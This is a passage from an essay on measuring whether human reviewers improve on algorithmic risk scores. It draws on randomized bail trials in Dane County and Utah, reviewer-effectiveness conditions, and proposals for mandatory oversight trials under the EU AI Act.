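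Nobody can observe the first kind of mistake directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the change. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would behave if released. The researchers don't know this number, but it should be about the same with and without the score. If the judge releases 60 such people without the score and 55 with it, unnecessary bail has risen from 10 to 15. The researchers can see the 60 and the 55, so they know that the score added five unnecessary bail decisions, although they never learn the 10 or the 15. In general:

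change in unnecessary bail = well-behaved releases without the score − well-behaved releases with it

This works only if the score has no effect on defendants' behavior except through the judge's decision. Defense lawyers in Dane County also got the score, so some defendants may have heard about it, but that seems unlikely to have changed whether they came to court.

Among 1,891 first arrests, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the rate of either mistake. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 25% after seeing it.

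The method gives only a range for the score alone, because when the recommendation was release but the judge set bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on release. The range was still enough to show that the judge improved on the algorithm, making significantly fewer unnecessary bail decisions whether or not the judge had seen the score. In the cases where the judge did not see it, the score would have required cash bail 36.5% of the time, compared with the judge's 25.2%.

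Whether the judge does better than the score depends on the weight given to an unnecessary bail decision relative to a release that ends in a violent offense or a missed court date. For violent offenses, the judge does better if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the offense. For missed court dates, unnecessary bail has to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those weights, the data do not show which is better. The score did not do better than the judge at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

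This result may differ from that of Angelova and colleagues, who found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, because they compared the two at equal release rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the county's own settings for the recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A different cut-off might have removed much of the judge's advantage. Their analysis also covers only one judge's record, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and that judge may be one of the minority who beat the algorithm.

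The data were also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the study in PNAS in September 2025 with the same main findings. They also tested Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date. It set unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

### The same score in Utah

A second randomized trial of the PSA produced very different findings about judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from written files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, they set cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. The figure was 46.1% in cases decided with the score.

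The score would have increased the use of cash bail in Dane County but reduced it in Utah. Trial results from one court are a poor guide to results in another, even when both use the same tool, because the recommendations and the judges differ.

Imai and colleagues also question what counts as a correct decision. A defendant might be rearrested only if released without bail, only if the judge sets bail, in both cases, or in neither. The Dane County analysis is based only on whether the defendant would be rearrested without bail, so it counts bail as correct even when he would be rearrested either way. If only 5% of Dane County's defendants responded to bail, many of the judge's "correct" bail decisions probably made no difference to whether the defendant was rearrested.

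To compare both outcomes, Imai and colleagues must assume that they observed everything that influenced the judges. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the police officers' written accounts of the arrests.

For rent claims the problem is smaller, because whether the man was entitled to the money does not depend on what the official decides.

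### What an effective reviewer needs

A trial can show that review fails without showing why. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce risks effectively. The examples in the last column come from elsewhere in public administration and software development.

| Condition | What it means for the rent official | Where it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | She can change the decision | Idaho's hearing officers could not raise a disability budget |
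| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognize a wrong score and what to do about it | Dutch officials reportedly saw that an application was high risk but not why |
| Self-control | She can choose an action, carry it out and keep her attention on the task | Programmers clicked through dozens of permission prompts |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent the harm | Polish clerks had reason to avoid trouble with supervisors |

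These conditions are most useful after a failed test. If officials miss planted errors in files that contain the employer's letter, better data will not help, and the agency should look at the officials' workload or incentives. If they find the errors but don't correct them, they probably lack authority or fear the consequences.

The conditions can't replace the test. They require "sufficient" power and "suitable" knowledge, and an agency can always claim that its staff have enough of both. An official might also seem to meet all four conditions but trust her own judgment too much and introduce more errors than she corrects. Her ignorance of her own limits may count as a lack of epistemic access, but the agency would discover it only by measuring her wrongful overrides.

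Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible. A reviewer who lacks one of them through no fault of her own is therefore a poor target for blame, which makes Elish's point about moral crumple zones more precise. People in that position seem to recognize this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those who had one.

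Even well-intentioned reviewers may do poorly if their task is badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers studied how participants experienced the work, so the workshops don't show whether the preferred methods catch more errors. An agency could test this by planting the same errors for reviewers using each method and comparing how many they catch.

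### Making trials mandatory

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, recommends that the Act require randomized trials of human oversight. The trials would be part of the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market, and would test whether people follow the system's good advice and reject or correct its bad advice. If the system had biases that reviewers could not prevent, nobody could use it in that form. The article also says the law should acknowledge that human oversight may never work for some systems.

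Article 14 of the Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but does not itself require a trial to show that oversight is effective in practice. The delayed technical standards could specify what evidence a provider needs. A weak standard might allow a stop button and a training manual as proof, while a better one would require a catch rate and a wrongful override rate, measured on enough cases to make both meaningful.

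A trial by the provider would also take place under different working conditions from the agency's. The provider of the rent software might show that officials catch 80% of its errors with 20 minutes per file, and the agency might then allow them only eight minutes. Green puts the duty to test on the agency, which makes more sense because the agency controls the workload, the files and the staff's authority. The best arrangement is probably for the provider to test whether the design can work and for the agency to repeat a smaller test under its own conditions.

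### Cost, ethics and what error rates leave out

Trials are slow. The Dane County trial enrolled its first cases in 2017 and produced its final report in 2024, and a vendor could replace its software several times in seven years. Much of that time was spent waiting to see what defendants would do. A benefits agency that tests its reviewers by planting errors and rechecking files could have results in months, and small towns that use the same software could pool their cases. It would make little sense to demand a large randomized trial for parking fines, but when software can lead to someone losing their home or liberty, the burden of a trial is small compared with the harm from a faulty system.

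Randomly giving people different procedures also seems unfair, since some will get the worse one. The objection is strongest when the agency has good reason to think one procedure is worse. It would be wrong to let software refuse a random half of rent claims without a human check just to see how many families suffer. The objection was weaker in Dane County, where a commissioner decided every case and nobody knew whether the score would help. James Greiner, one of the researchers, points out in Dane County CJC that well-meant reforms sometimes do harm. Introducing a reform everywhere without a test is also an experiment, but nobody learns much from it. Planted errors raise a different problem, because a false file must never harm a real claimant. The agency can prevent this by using invented claimants or by stopping the decision before it takes effect.

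Reviewers who know they are being tested may work harder than usual, so a trial can overstate how well review works. If managers hide the test completely, reviewers may see it as a trap. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that a few of their files are tests without saying which, and to do this permanently so that any extra care becomes part of the normal procedure. Managers should use the results to fix workloads and screens before using them to discipline anyone, or reviewers will start overriding correct scores to be safe.

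The last objection is that error rates leave out the other purposes of review. A claimant may value a human hearing even if the official makes slightly more mistakes than the software. That is a good reason not to let the formula decide everything, but an agency that has promised reviewers will catch errors should still measure them. If a legislature wants hearings for the sake of dignity, it can require them and accept some additional errors. It would then need to test other things, such as whether claimants got to speak and whether the official had read their letters.
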